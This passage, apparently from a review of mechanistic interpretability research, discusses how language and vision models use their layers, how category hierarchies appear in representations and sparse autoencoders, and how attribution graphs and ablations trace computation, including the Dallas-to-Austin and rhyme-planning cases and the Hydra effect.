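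A single change can still have a substantial effect, since a match of 72% means that it altered more than a quarter of the predictions. Averages over ordinary text can also hide the effect on tasks that depend heavily on layer order. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) note that earlier studies of skipping and swapping layers all found models to be less robust on mathematics, so they used mostly maths problems in their own experiments.

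### The second half of the network

Csordás and colleagues examined Llama 3.1 70B, mainly on ten problems from the maths dataset GSM8K. To see which layers depend on which, they skipped layer s and measured the effect on what a later layer l adds to the residual stream:

effect of s on l = ‖normal addition − addition with s skipped‖ / ‖normal addition‖

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers did much more than skipping one in the second half. The late layers still mattered about as much as the early ones for the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers adjust the next-word probabilities largely independently of one another, which could explain why swapping them hurts performance so little.

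In a second version of the experiment, the researchers skipped layers only at earlier words and measured the effect on later words. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. At about the midpoint, each layer's addition also became smaller compared with the residual stream, and layers switched from mostly cancelling what was already there to mostly strengthening it.

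The middle of Sonnet's three regions, which runs from 38% to 92% of depth, may contain two groups of its own, which would resolve its apparent conflict with this division into halves. Gurnee and colleagues found that the attention heads that copy J-space content between positions are concentrated in the first half of that region, up to about 65% of depth. The layers after that may work mainly on the current word, much like the second half of Llama. The France experiment also fits this division.

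Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more layers. They computed a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later words. With 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of steps in factual questions. They found no evidence that the models solve one part of a problem and then use the result in a deeper layer.

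This seems to conflict with the spider experiment, where swapping the animal took effect at earlier layers than swapping the number of legs. The model may complete both steps within the same range of layers, in which case the depth score would stay flat even though one step followed the other. An average over 20 questions could also miss a shift of a layer or two. The two results also come from different models. In a smaller experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on maths alone, and those models did use more layers for later steps. So the transformer design does not force a model to use the same depth for every problem.

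### A few images can create a block

In vision networks, the inputs a researcher chooses can determine whether blocks appear. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied large image classifiers whose CKA tables contained a wide block of similar layers. Within the block, a single direction accounted for most of the variation in the activations. When one direction dominates, CKA measures little more than whether two layers order the images similarly along it.

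A small group of images produced that direction. These images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same design but a different seed. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the most dominant 10% of images, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. The block therefore reflected a real property of the data, but which property depended on the seed.

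Randomly changing the colours of the training images weakened the block, and a training method that suppressed the dominant direction prevented it from forming without making the network worse on new images. A visible block therefore does not prove that its layers share a job the network needs.

This objection doesn't apply directly to the table for Sonnet. Its items are tokens, not inputs, and each J-lens vector comes from an average over 1,000 prompts, so no single text can appear as an item. But the formula is the same, and it could go wrong in similar ways:

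- Some tokens may have much longer vectors than others. Dot products grow with length, so these tokens would count for more in the table.
- Many vectors may share a few directions. This is a particular risk in the early region, where the J-lens vectors occupy few dimensions.
- A few prompts may dominate the average. Gurnee and colleagues found that derivatives sometimes vary enormously between prompts. Using medians instead of means made little difference to how well the lens found unspoken steps, but this didn't test the blocks.

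A simple check would be to remove the tokens with the longest vectors and recompute the table, as Nguyen and colleagues did with images. The blending experiment avoids the problem because it uses neither CKA nor the lens. It supports the boundary at 38% but not the one at 92%.

### Looking for the same layout in other models

Elie's informal comparison, *J-space, open models*, suggests that the three blocks aren't unique to Claude. Elie describes the project as "vibe coded", with an AI agent helping to design the experiments, running them almost autonomously and writing most of the article. Elie also says this isn't an area of personal expertise, so the results are best treated as leads to follow up.

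The project computed J-lens vectors for 4,096 common tokens. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the CKA table again showed an early block, a long middle block and a small late block. Two lenses fitted independently to the same model had a CKA of about 0.997, so the geometry hardly depends on the fit. CKA between different models at matching depths was only 0.5 to 0.7. Fitting the lens on a different kind of text also changed the measurements.

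Elie's results are also relevant to the problem of dominant directions. In the middle layers, the vectors spread over the equivalent of 200 to 600 equally important directions, so no single direction can carry more than about 7% of the variation, compared with more than half in the image classifiers. CKA squares these shares, so a direction with 7% could still have a disproportionate influence if the rest of the variation were spread very thinly.

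The late boundary looks less stable. In six open models, the project measured how much of a small change at each layer carries over from the current word to the next. That share dropped at 60% to 70% of depth in every model. The article places this drop at the end of the middle block, well before the 92% reported for Sonnet. The drop is closer to the depth where Sonnet's copying heads become less common, so the two projects may be using different changes to mark the end of the same region.

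Similar representations don't guarantee similar boundaries between blocks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the J-lens vectors of language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, and extends the result to video models. CKA ignores rotation, so it would count such models as similar. But this similarity is in how the tokens are arranged, and two models could share that arrangement even if their blocks began at different depths.

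Csordás and colleagues compared the order of layers more directly, without a lens. They trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B, which was trained independently but shares its vocabulary. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer 40% of the way through one model corresponds roughly to the layer 40% of the way through the other. The larger model seems to spread similar processing over more layers. Networks that changed smoothly from layer to layer, without distinct groups, would produce the same pattern, so this is better evidence that the models process in the same order than that their groups of layers have the same boundaries.

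## Broad and narrow categories inside a layer

A category tree can exist within a single layer, so researchers can look for one without comparing layers. They first looked at individual neurons, and later at the angles between directions and at the features that a second network learns from the activations. With all of these methods, some signs of a tree appear simply because the examples of a broad category, such as animals, include those of a narrower one, such as dogs.

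### Neurons for "animal" in image classifiers

ImageNet, the photo collection behind many image classifiers, has labels such as "husky" and "Persian cat" but none for "dog" or "animal". Wang, Lee and Qi (2022), in *HINT*, asked whether networks form the broader categories anyway. They took these categories from WordNet, a database that records which English nouns name kinds of which others. For "mammal", the method works like this at a chosen layer:

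1. Measure how strongly the network's score for the category depends on each position in the layer, averaging over noisy copies of each photograph.
2. Rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. Positions at 0.5 or above count as "mammal", and the rest as background.
3. Train a linear classifier to distinguish activations at mammal positions from background and from other categories.
4. Keep a random subset of neurons, scramble the rest, and retrain the classifier with and without the neuron of interest. The average change in its output is the neuron's score.

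The last step estimates a Shapley value, a measure from game theory that also credits a neuron for helping only in combination with others.

In a late layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network, neuron 445 contributed more than any other to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it also contributed to "canine". Two other neurons contributed to both "reptile" and "bird". "Bird" and "car" also shared neurons, which made less sense, and the bird classifier responded to car wheels.

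Wang and colleagues conclude that the network embeds a hierarchy in its neurons without being trained on the broader labels. But the tree came from WordNet, and a photo of a husky is a training example for the "canine", "carnivore", "mammal" and "animal" classifiers. A neuron that detects fur or muzzles could therefore rank highly for all four, even if the network had no category of mammals. Training the "mammal" classifier without any dogs would show how much of neuron 445's high score depends on this overlap.

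### What a child adds to its parent

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, made a more exact claim about language models, starting from what a vector for "animal" should do. Adding it to the model's final vector should make animal words more likely without changing their odds relative to each other. If it also favoured "dog" over "cat", it would be a mixture of "animal" and "dog".

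The odds between two words depend only on the difference between their scores. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, and every other word a dot product of zero (given a suitable choice of origin). Here is an example in three dimensions:

animal = (1, 0, 0), dog = (1, 1, 0), cat = (1, 0, 1)

These are the category vectors. The words themselves have their own vectors, the rows of the unembedding matrix, and the following rows would satisfy the requirement:

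| Word | Its row | Dot product with animal | With dog | With cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| husky | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Siamese | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| sparrow | (1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| teapot | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector to the model's final vector raises the scores of the three animals by 1 each and leaves "teapot" alone. Now take the difference between child and parent, dog − animal = (0, 1, 0). Adding this raises "husky" by 1, lowers "Siamese" and "sparrow" by 1, and again leaves "teapot" alone, so it favours dogs over other animals. The animal vector must not affect that choice. The two vectors are therefore perpendicular:

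(dog − animal) · animal = (0, 1, 0) · (1, 0, 0) = 0

By the same reasoning, dog − cat = (0, 1, −1) is perpendicular to "animal". The dog and cat vectors have a cosine of 0.5, not 0, because both contain the "animal" vector.

The result depends on how one measures angles. Park and colleagues first subtract the average row from all rows and then whiten the space, stretching it until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. A matching change to the model's final vector keeps its predictions the same. Without whitening, the perpendicular pattern disappears. The method also works only at the final layer, so the theorem does not yet cover how earlier layers represent categories such as dogs.

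### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the prediction on Gemma-2B, a small Google language model with 2,048 numbers per activation, and found similar results in LLaMA-3-8B. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they looked for a direction along which its words all score about the same and clearly differently from other words.

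The researchers estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. The held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the rows among the words, the held-out members also scored close to 0, so the categories correspond to structure in the trained rows.

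They also added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the final vector. This raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, while the average change between mammal words and reptile words was only −0.06. The standard deviation of the mammal-reptile changes was 1.22, so many individual pairs did shift. This intervention is simpler than patching a middle layer, because the change in each word's score is the dot product of the added vector and that word's row in the unembedding matrix. That change is the same for every prompt, so it describes the matrix and not anything that earlier layers compute.

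To test the main prediction, they measured the cosine between each parent and the difference between child and parent. It was close to 0, as the theory requires, but it was also close to 0 after they shuffled the rows, which made the categories meaningless.

A case with two words explains why. Let a and b be perpendicular vectors of length 1. Suppose the category "dog" contains only the first word, "animal" contains both, and each category's vector is the average of its words:

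dog = a, animal = (a + b)/2

(dog − animal) · animal = (a − b)/2 · (a + b)/2 = (1 − 1)/4 = 0

The angle comes out right because the narrow set lies inside the broad one, regardless of what the words mean. To remove this effect, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that the child's sample no longer lay wholly inside the parent's. In this control, which provides most of the evidence for the result, the cosine stayed close to 0 with the real rows but moved to about −0.2 with shuffled rows, a large value in a space of this size.

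### Nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the geometry is trivial. They ran the original code on made-up categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and got similar plots. Words for joy were also roughly perpendicular to "sadness", although opposites should point in opposite directions. Random, untrained rows produced the same shapes too.

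Their explanation begins with a vocabulary of six letters and a model with at least six dimensions, where whitening makes all six rows exactly perpendicular. If a, b and c are "bleggs", the other three are "rubes", and each blegg has its own subcategory, the theorem holds, as it does for any other consistent scheme. Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so its rows can't all be perpendicular, but random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two of them typically differs from 0 by only about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

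This is a good objection to the plots and to treating a right angle between two separate concepts as a discovery. It also undermines another result from Park and colleagues, that sets such as {mammal, bird, fish} form the corners of a simple shape, because random categories do too.

The objection is weaker against the parent-child test. (dog − animal) · animal is 0 only if the projection of the dog vector onto the animal vector equals the animal vector, and unrelated vectors don't have this property. If "dog" and "animal" were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine in the test would be −0.71. The blegg scheme passes because the letters of each subcategory belong to the category, the same effect as in the two-word case. Shuffling the rows turns every WordNet category into a nonsense category, and in the test with separate samples, these nonsense categories failed while the real ones passed.

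### Words that appear near each other

The real rows could also pass for a reason that has little to do with how the model handles categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the fact that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They measured how this tendency falls with the number of steps d between two words and, for a small tree of organisms, compared the results with the fitted curve

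f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

Take "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree". Each word has a value of 1.97 with itself. Bird and fish are two steps apart, through "animal", and have a value of 0.17. Bird and flower are four steps apart and have a value of 0.01. A method that builds word vectors from these values will give them a certain amount of variation along each contrast:

- Animals against plants: 1.97 + 0.17 − 2 × 0.01, or about 2.11
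- Bird against fish: 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80

The broad division therefore has a stronger direction than the narrow ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this ordering holds for the leading splits in any regular binary tree whose curve is positive and falls with distance.

They then sampled thousands of small trees from WordNet and compared the predicted directions with those in Gemma 2B's unembedding matrix and in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from nearby words. Both matched the prediction much better than they did when the labels were shuffled. Vectors built from the fitted curve alone also nearly passed Park and colleagues' parent-child test, with cosines close to but not exactly 0.

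The pattern is not trivial, because it reflects real regularities in language. But a model could acquire it just by learning which words occur together, with no mechanism devoted to categories. Nava and Wyart add that the pattern may still be useful to the model. Their theory covers only word2vec-style training, and they left out words with several meanings, which a language model needs context to interpret.

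### Parents and ancestors in the middle layers

Fixed rows for single tokens can't show what a model does with "Babe Ruth" or "Tokyo" partway through a sentence. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied this in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models, using hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. (The places form a part-whole hierarchy, since Tokyo is a part of Japan and not a kind of Japan.)

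For texts such as "Tokyo is part of Japan", they averaged the derivatives of a later layer's activation at "Japan" with respect to the activation at "Tokyo". This gives a matrix like the Jacobian lens's, but for a single relation. An approximate inverse of the matrix turns "Japan" into a direction at the position of "Tokyo". The method classifies a place as part of Japan if its activation extends further along that direction than along any other country's.

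The researchers fitted the matrices on some branches, such as Europe and the Americas, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa. To test whether the directions matter, they subtracted the old parent's direction, added a new one, and checked whether the model now gave the new parent a higher probability. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five domains:

| How the researchers found the directions | Correct parent read from the activation | Edit made the new parent more likely than the old |
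|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's activations | 40% | 16% |
| Linear classifier | 55% | 35% |
| Averaged derivatives | 75% | 56% |

Edits of the same size in random directions succeeded only 0.14% of the time. But the method could sometimes read a parent category that edits couldn't change. In Qwen3 14B, it read an organism's parent category correctly 80% of the time, while edits worked 12% of the time. Directions fitted on one domain often identified parents in another, but edits using them mostly failed, so the models don't seem to have one general direction for moving from a child to its parent.

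If the tree is more than a list of separate facts, moving Tokyo from Japan to France should also move it from Asia to Europe, while moving it to China should leave the continent alone. Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent and then asked about each level. For places in Llama 3.1 8B, the edits had the intended effect this often:

| Type of edit, with Tokyo as the example | Country | Region | Continent |
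|---|---|---|---|
| Japan to China | Changed in 42% | Stayed the same in 85% | Stayed the same in 85% |
| Japan to France | Changed in 30% | Changed in 56% | Changed in 63% |

The pattern broadly follows the tree, which is better evidence than reading out one level at a time. Oddly, the continent in the second row changed about twice as often as the country, so in many cases the model must have placed Tokyo in Europe but not in France. The edit probably carries some information about Europe directly, so the model doesn't have to infer the continent from the country, and Sakata and colleagues don't claim that it does. They made each edit at every layer, so the experiment can't show which layer holds the tree.

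### Sparse autoencoders

All of these methods need a list of categories in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns its own features from unlabelled activations. It is a small second network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f(x) = σ(Wₑ(x − b))

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b

The first line turns the activation into a list of feature strengths. The matrix Wₑ has one row for each feature, b is a constant vector, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero, for instance by keeping only the k largest. The second line rebuilds the activation as x̂, the sum of the active features' directions weighted by their strengths. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction. Training reduces the squared error ‖x̂ − x‖².

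In *Tree SAE*, for example, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 24,576 features on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries. On average, 32 to 80 features were active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to from the texts that activate it most.

Training a dictionary to keep few features active can make it leave out broad categories. Suppose a layer represents dogs as (1, 1, 0) and cats as (1, 0, 1), as in the earlier example. A dictionary that matches the tree would have features for "animal" (1, 0, 0), "what makes it a dog" (0, 1, 0) and "what makes it a cat" (0, 0, 1), and would need two of them for each dog or cat. A dictionary with only (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) needs one feature per animal and makes no errors. Training therefore favors the second dictionary, although it has no "animal" feature.

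In feature splitting, several narrow features replace a broad one. This tends to get worse as the dictionary grows, because there is room for more special cases. Cao and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation. A tree of categories drawn from such a dictionary will have siblings without a parent, and the number of siblings will depend on the dictionary's size.

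Feature absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature still exists. Suppose one feature fires on words that start with S and another fires on "snake". The snake feature's direction can include the information that the word starts with S. The broad feature then adds nothing on "snake", and because training favors fewer active features, it ends up firing on words that start with S except "snake". In the animal example, a dictionary with (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) would use the first feature for parrots and only the second for dogs. A researcher who checked whether "animal" fires whenever "dog" does would find that the two never fire together, and would leave dogs out of the animal branch.

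First letters make a convenient test because it is clear which words start with S. Researchers train a probe for the letter, pick out the SAE features that best match it, and count the words these features miss. To test for splitting, they check whether adding another feature makes the letter noticeably easier to detect.

### Autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy

Matryoshka SAEs (2025) train the first group of features to reconstruct the activation alone, the first two groups to reconstruct it together, and so on up to the full dictionary. If "starts with S" is in the first group and doesn't activate on "snake", the first group's reconstruction gets worse, and a snake feature in a later group can't make up for that. Early features therefore tend to stay general. The design doesn't record which narrow feature belongs to which broad one, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

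Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the links into the network. Two of the authors, Park and Veitch, also worked on the geometry of categories, and the design follows that result. Each parent feature has a small dictionary of children, which runs only if the parent is active:

x̂ = sum over active parents j of [ zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ · SAEⱼ(Dⱼx) ]

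Here zⱼ is the strength of parent j and dⱼ is its direction. The matrix Dⱼ compresses the activation to 4 or 8 numbers, SAEⱼ selects one child out of 16 or 64, and Uⱼ converts the result back to full size. "Corgi" is then "dog" plus whatever separates corgis from other dogs, just as (1, 1, 0) is (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0). A child can fire only when its parent does, so it can't replace its own parent.

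Muchane and colleagues trained this SAE on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B as it processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level features, and one version matched a standard SAE that needed four times the computation. It also showed less absorption on first letters.

In another test, they translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest features at the end of each version. Since the meaning is the same, the features should be too. From the figures they report, English and French shared about 3.1 of the eight features in the standard SAE and 3.8 in the hierarchical one. The hierarchical SAE increased the overlap by between 0.7 and 0.9 features for all six language pairs. Even then, English shared fewer than half its features with each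 of the other languages.

The child features are often sensible, but many aren't subtypes of their parent. A "marriage" feature had children for divorce, engagement and marriage. A "Bay Area" feature had one for Stanford, a place within the region, and an "airports" feature had one for airport size. The architecture seems to learn more specific versions of a context, including subcategories, parts and associated topics.

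### When firing together isn't enough

To find parents and children in an ordinary dictionary, researchers usually look at how often the two fire together:

coverage = (inputs on which both fire) / (inputs on which the child fires)

A coverage value near 1 means that the child almost never fires without the parent. Cao and colleagues show that unrelated features can also have high coverage. One feature fired on about 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, yet many unrelated features had perfect coverage with it. Another parent feature responded to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its supposed children did as well, but a third fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was only very weakly active on those words, but any activity counts towards coverage.

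They therefore add a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child fires and treat the probe's direction, d*, as the true direction of the child's concept. Parent and child must both point partly along it:

score = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

If d* points along "dog", which is (0.71, 0.71, 0) after scaling to length 1, then the child (0, 1, 0) and the parent (1, 0, 0) both score 0.71. The political feature fails because it is perpendicular to d*, and a perpendicular feature scores 0 however often it fires.

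The second requirement isn't enough by itself either, because it can favor a poor parent. A feature for tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly", apparently number prefixes, matched the direction for "Monday" slightly better than the time feature did.

The Tree SAE enforces both requirements during training. Its features are arranged in two or four tiers, and each feature below the top can have at most one parent in a higher tier. A feature with a parent can fire only if the parent does. Each tier, together with the tiers above it, must reconstruct the activation, which pushes parents to cover part of what their children represent. Every few thousand steps, training also moves unused children to parents whose inputs are still poorly reconstructed.

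On GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and both did better than a standard SAE. The Tree SAE also reconstructed activations better than either of the others. The Matching Pursuit SAE, another hierarchical design, reconstructed them better still but did worse than the standard SAE on splitting and absorption. With a dictionary of about 6,000 features, the Tree SAE had less splitting and absorption than the Matryoshka SAE, but the two were about equal with 49,000 features.

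Cao and colleagues also counted how many parent-child pairs met both requirements, and the Tree SAE had substantially more than the others. This is the least surprising result, because the rule for firing guarantees the first requirement and they designed the training loss to encourage the second. Some pairs in the finished tree still did not meet both, and they report that the rigid structure leaves more features unused than other designs do.

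### A tree in the tool or a tree in the network

A Tree SAE produces a tree from any activations, just as the algorithm behind the digit-recognition trees always produces splits. The SAE's rules prevent the "Monday" feature from firing without its parent, so this pattern can't be evidence about GPT-2.

Better reconstruction is not much stronger as evidence. The hierarchical SAE adds 16 or 64 child features to every parent, and extra features would reduce the error on many kinds of data, with or without categories. A useful control would be to train the same SAE on random vectors with the same averages and correlations as the real activations. If the hierarchy helped just as much there, the improvement would not be evidence of categories. Cao and colleagues' comparison of different SAEs on real activations shows which one works best but doesn't rule this out. Muchane and colleagues mention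 the Switch SAE, which also runs only part of its dictionary at a time but has no broad and narrow levels. Comparing it with a hierarchical SAE of the same size would help separate the benefit of the hierarchy from the benefit of running only part of the dictionary.

The first-letter tests are more informative because the right answers come from outside the SAE. When a hierarchical design recovers "starts with S" for words that a standard SAE misses, the representations evidently contain that broad property. This supports the existence of the broad feature, but not its link to any particular child. The most convincing evidence for such a link would come from intervening on the model. Removing the "animal" feature should make all animal words less likely without changing the odds between "husky" and "Siamese", and removing "dog" should have a different but equally specific effect. The edits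 by Sakata and colleagues come closest to this test, but they followed the tree only part of the time.

A tree also rules out some structures. In Hinton's example, dogs belong with wolves as canines and with cats as pets, but the Tree SAE allows each feature only one parent. It would have to place "dog" under one of the two or learn it twice, and the result might differ between seeds. Some WordNet categories also have several parents. Park and colleagues used one parent for each, and Nava and Wyart used the parents that made the tree deepest, so the reference tree in these experiments depends partly on how the researchers simplified WordNet.

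## Tracing how one layer's features build the next

A probe or lens can find "ear" at one layer and "husky" at a later one, and a sparse autoencoder can arrange features in a tree, but neither result shows that the network computes "husky" from "ear". To show that, a researcher has to examine the connections between features, which in some image classifiers they can do by reading the weights.

### A car detector read from its weights

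In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how one layer's features build the next in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each of its neurons multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights, adds the results, and outputs zero if the total is negative. If a researcher knows what the neurons in two adjacent layers detect, the weights between them show how the later features are built from the earlier ones.

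One neuron fairly late in the network detects cars. Its inputs include earlier detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and each input has a separate weight for every position in a small patch of the image. The neuron looks for windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom. Here is a simplified version with two inputs and two positions:

| Earlier detector | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
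|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | −1 |
| Wheels | −1 | 2 |

A car with its windows above its wheels gives the neuron an input of 2 + 2 = 4. The same car upside down gives −1 − 1 = −2, so the neuron outputs zero. These weights are much better evidence of composition than finding wheels in one layer and cars in the next, because the network uses them to compute the later activation.

Each neuron that detects curves has positive weights from detectors of smaller curves, arranged along the line of the larger curve, and negative weights from detectors with the opposite orientation. Olah and colleagues put this description to a harder test by setting all the weights by hand to follow it, and the result behaved much like the original. They also traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers, with one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other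 and then feed neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

These accounts leave out many smaller weights whose role is unknown. In the layer after the car detector, the network seemed to spread "car" over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Another neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. They make weights harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 connections.

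Spreading one feature over many neurons is called "superposition", and it may let a network represent more features than it has neurons. For example, if the same neurons respond to both cars and dogs, later layers can still distinguish the two as long as they rarely appear together. If this is right, a researcher has to separate the features before tracing how they connect.

### From neurons to an attribution graph

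Language models have the same problem with mixed neurons, and attention adds another by moving information between words. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) presented a method that deals with both problems and tested it on an 18-layer model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) then applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on each other.

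Its main tool is a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. But an autoencoder rebuilds its own input, while a transcoder reads what goes into the feed-forward networks and predicts what comes out. In simplified form:

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ · hₗ)

m̂ₖ = sum of fᵢ · dᵢ,ₖ over all features i from layers up to k

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, which reads the residual stream at layer l along the direction eᵢ. The feature writes the vector dᵢ,ₖ at layer k, and m̂ₖ is the predicted output of that layer's feed-forward network. A feature that reads at layer 5 can write at layer 5 and every later layer, so the graph doesn't need a new "Texas" feature each time the model reinforces it.

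The whole procedure goes like this:

1. Train the transcoder. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. Run the prompt and record the difference between each feed-forward network's real output and the predicted one. Add these differences to the graph as "error nodes", so that the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original.
3. Freeze the attention pattern, which determines how much each word draws on each earlier word, at its values for this prompt.
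4. Calculate the effect of each active feature on every later one.
5. Prune the features and connections that contribute little to the answer.
6. Group features with related meanings by hand into "supernodes".
7. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Step 3 makes step 4 simple. With attention frozen, everything between two features is multiplication and addition, so the effect of feature s on feature t is

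effect = fₛ × w

where w is the total strength of the routes from s to t. For example, if "Dallas" has a strength of 4 and w is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the input of "Texas". If that input is 2.5 in total, "Dallas" accounts for 80% of it.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it output "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

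The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin", which operate at the same time. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model to say a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together then activate "say Austin".

To test this, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model, by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal strength:

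- Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". The model named the capitals of other states.
- Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas".
- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then tried to change the intermediate step. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt gave them a matching set of "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps to other places worked too, but those that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

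The swap is good evidence for the second step, because the graph predicted the new answer and nothing in the prompt mentioned California. It doesn't test the first step, from Dallas to Texas. The evidence for that step comes from inhibiting "Dallas", and part of it is weaker than it looks because Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer. Before that layer, direct effects on other features must match the graph, whatever the model would otherwise have done. They therefore give more weight to changes in the model's answer, such as the switch to other state capitals.

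### A rhyme chosen before the line

A graph can also connect features at different words. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the second line began, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These features then promoted "rabbit" as the last word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to find the rhyme only when it reached that word.

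To check where the planning happened, the researchers intervened at one position at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and activating "green", a feature for a planned word in another poem. Only the intervention at the line break affected the final word. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

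### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, so the Dallas example doesn't show how often the model reasons in two steps. Even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does on that prompt.

Some of the missing computation is in the error nodes. These affect later features like any other node, but nobody can interpret them. If most of the input to "Texas" came from error nodes, the graph would show where the model used "Texas" but not how it arrived at it.

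Because attention is frozen, a graph also can't explain why an attention head attended to "Dallas", even though it can show that information about Texas reached the last word. In a task where the main difficulty is finding the right word to attend to, this missing explanation could be the most important part of the computation.

The transcoder learns to match the feed-forward networks' outputs, so it might also do this through a chain of several features that has no counterpart in the model. Lindsey and colleagues call this "mechanistic unfaithfulness". It is one reason to treat the graph as a hypothesis. Another is that several circuits can sometimes account for the same behaviour. Grouping the features also takes judgement, although the researchers fixed their groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

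### When later layers make up the loss

Interventions can also be hard to interpret, because backup components can compensate for part of whatever a researcher removes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this compensation in *The Hydra Effect*.

They used a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured the importance of each layer in two ways:

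- Its direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The unembedding step gives this number without changing the run.
- Its total effect is how far that score falls when the researcher replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt and lets all later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's own contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes that contribution and can also disrupt later layers.

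Suppose attention layer 18 adds 4 points to the score of "baseball". When the researcher ablates it, a later attention layer adds 1.8 points more than before. Some later feed-forward networks normally subtract from the top answer's score, and they now subtract 1 point less. The total effect is then

4 − 1.8 − 1 = 1.2

so ablation makes the layer look less than a third as important as it was in the original run. In this example, later layers restore 70% of the loss, which is about what McGrath and colleagues found in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest.

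The compensation was also predictable. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated, though this doesn't mean they restored 92% of the score. In the earlier of these layers, much of the compensation came from attention. By layer 23, nearly all of it came from feed-forward networks subtracting less.

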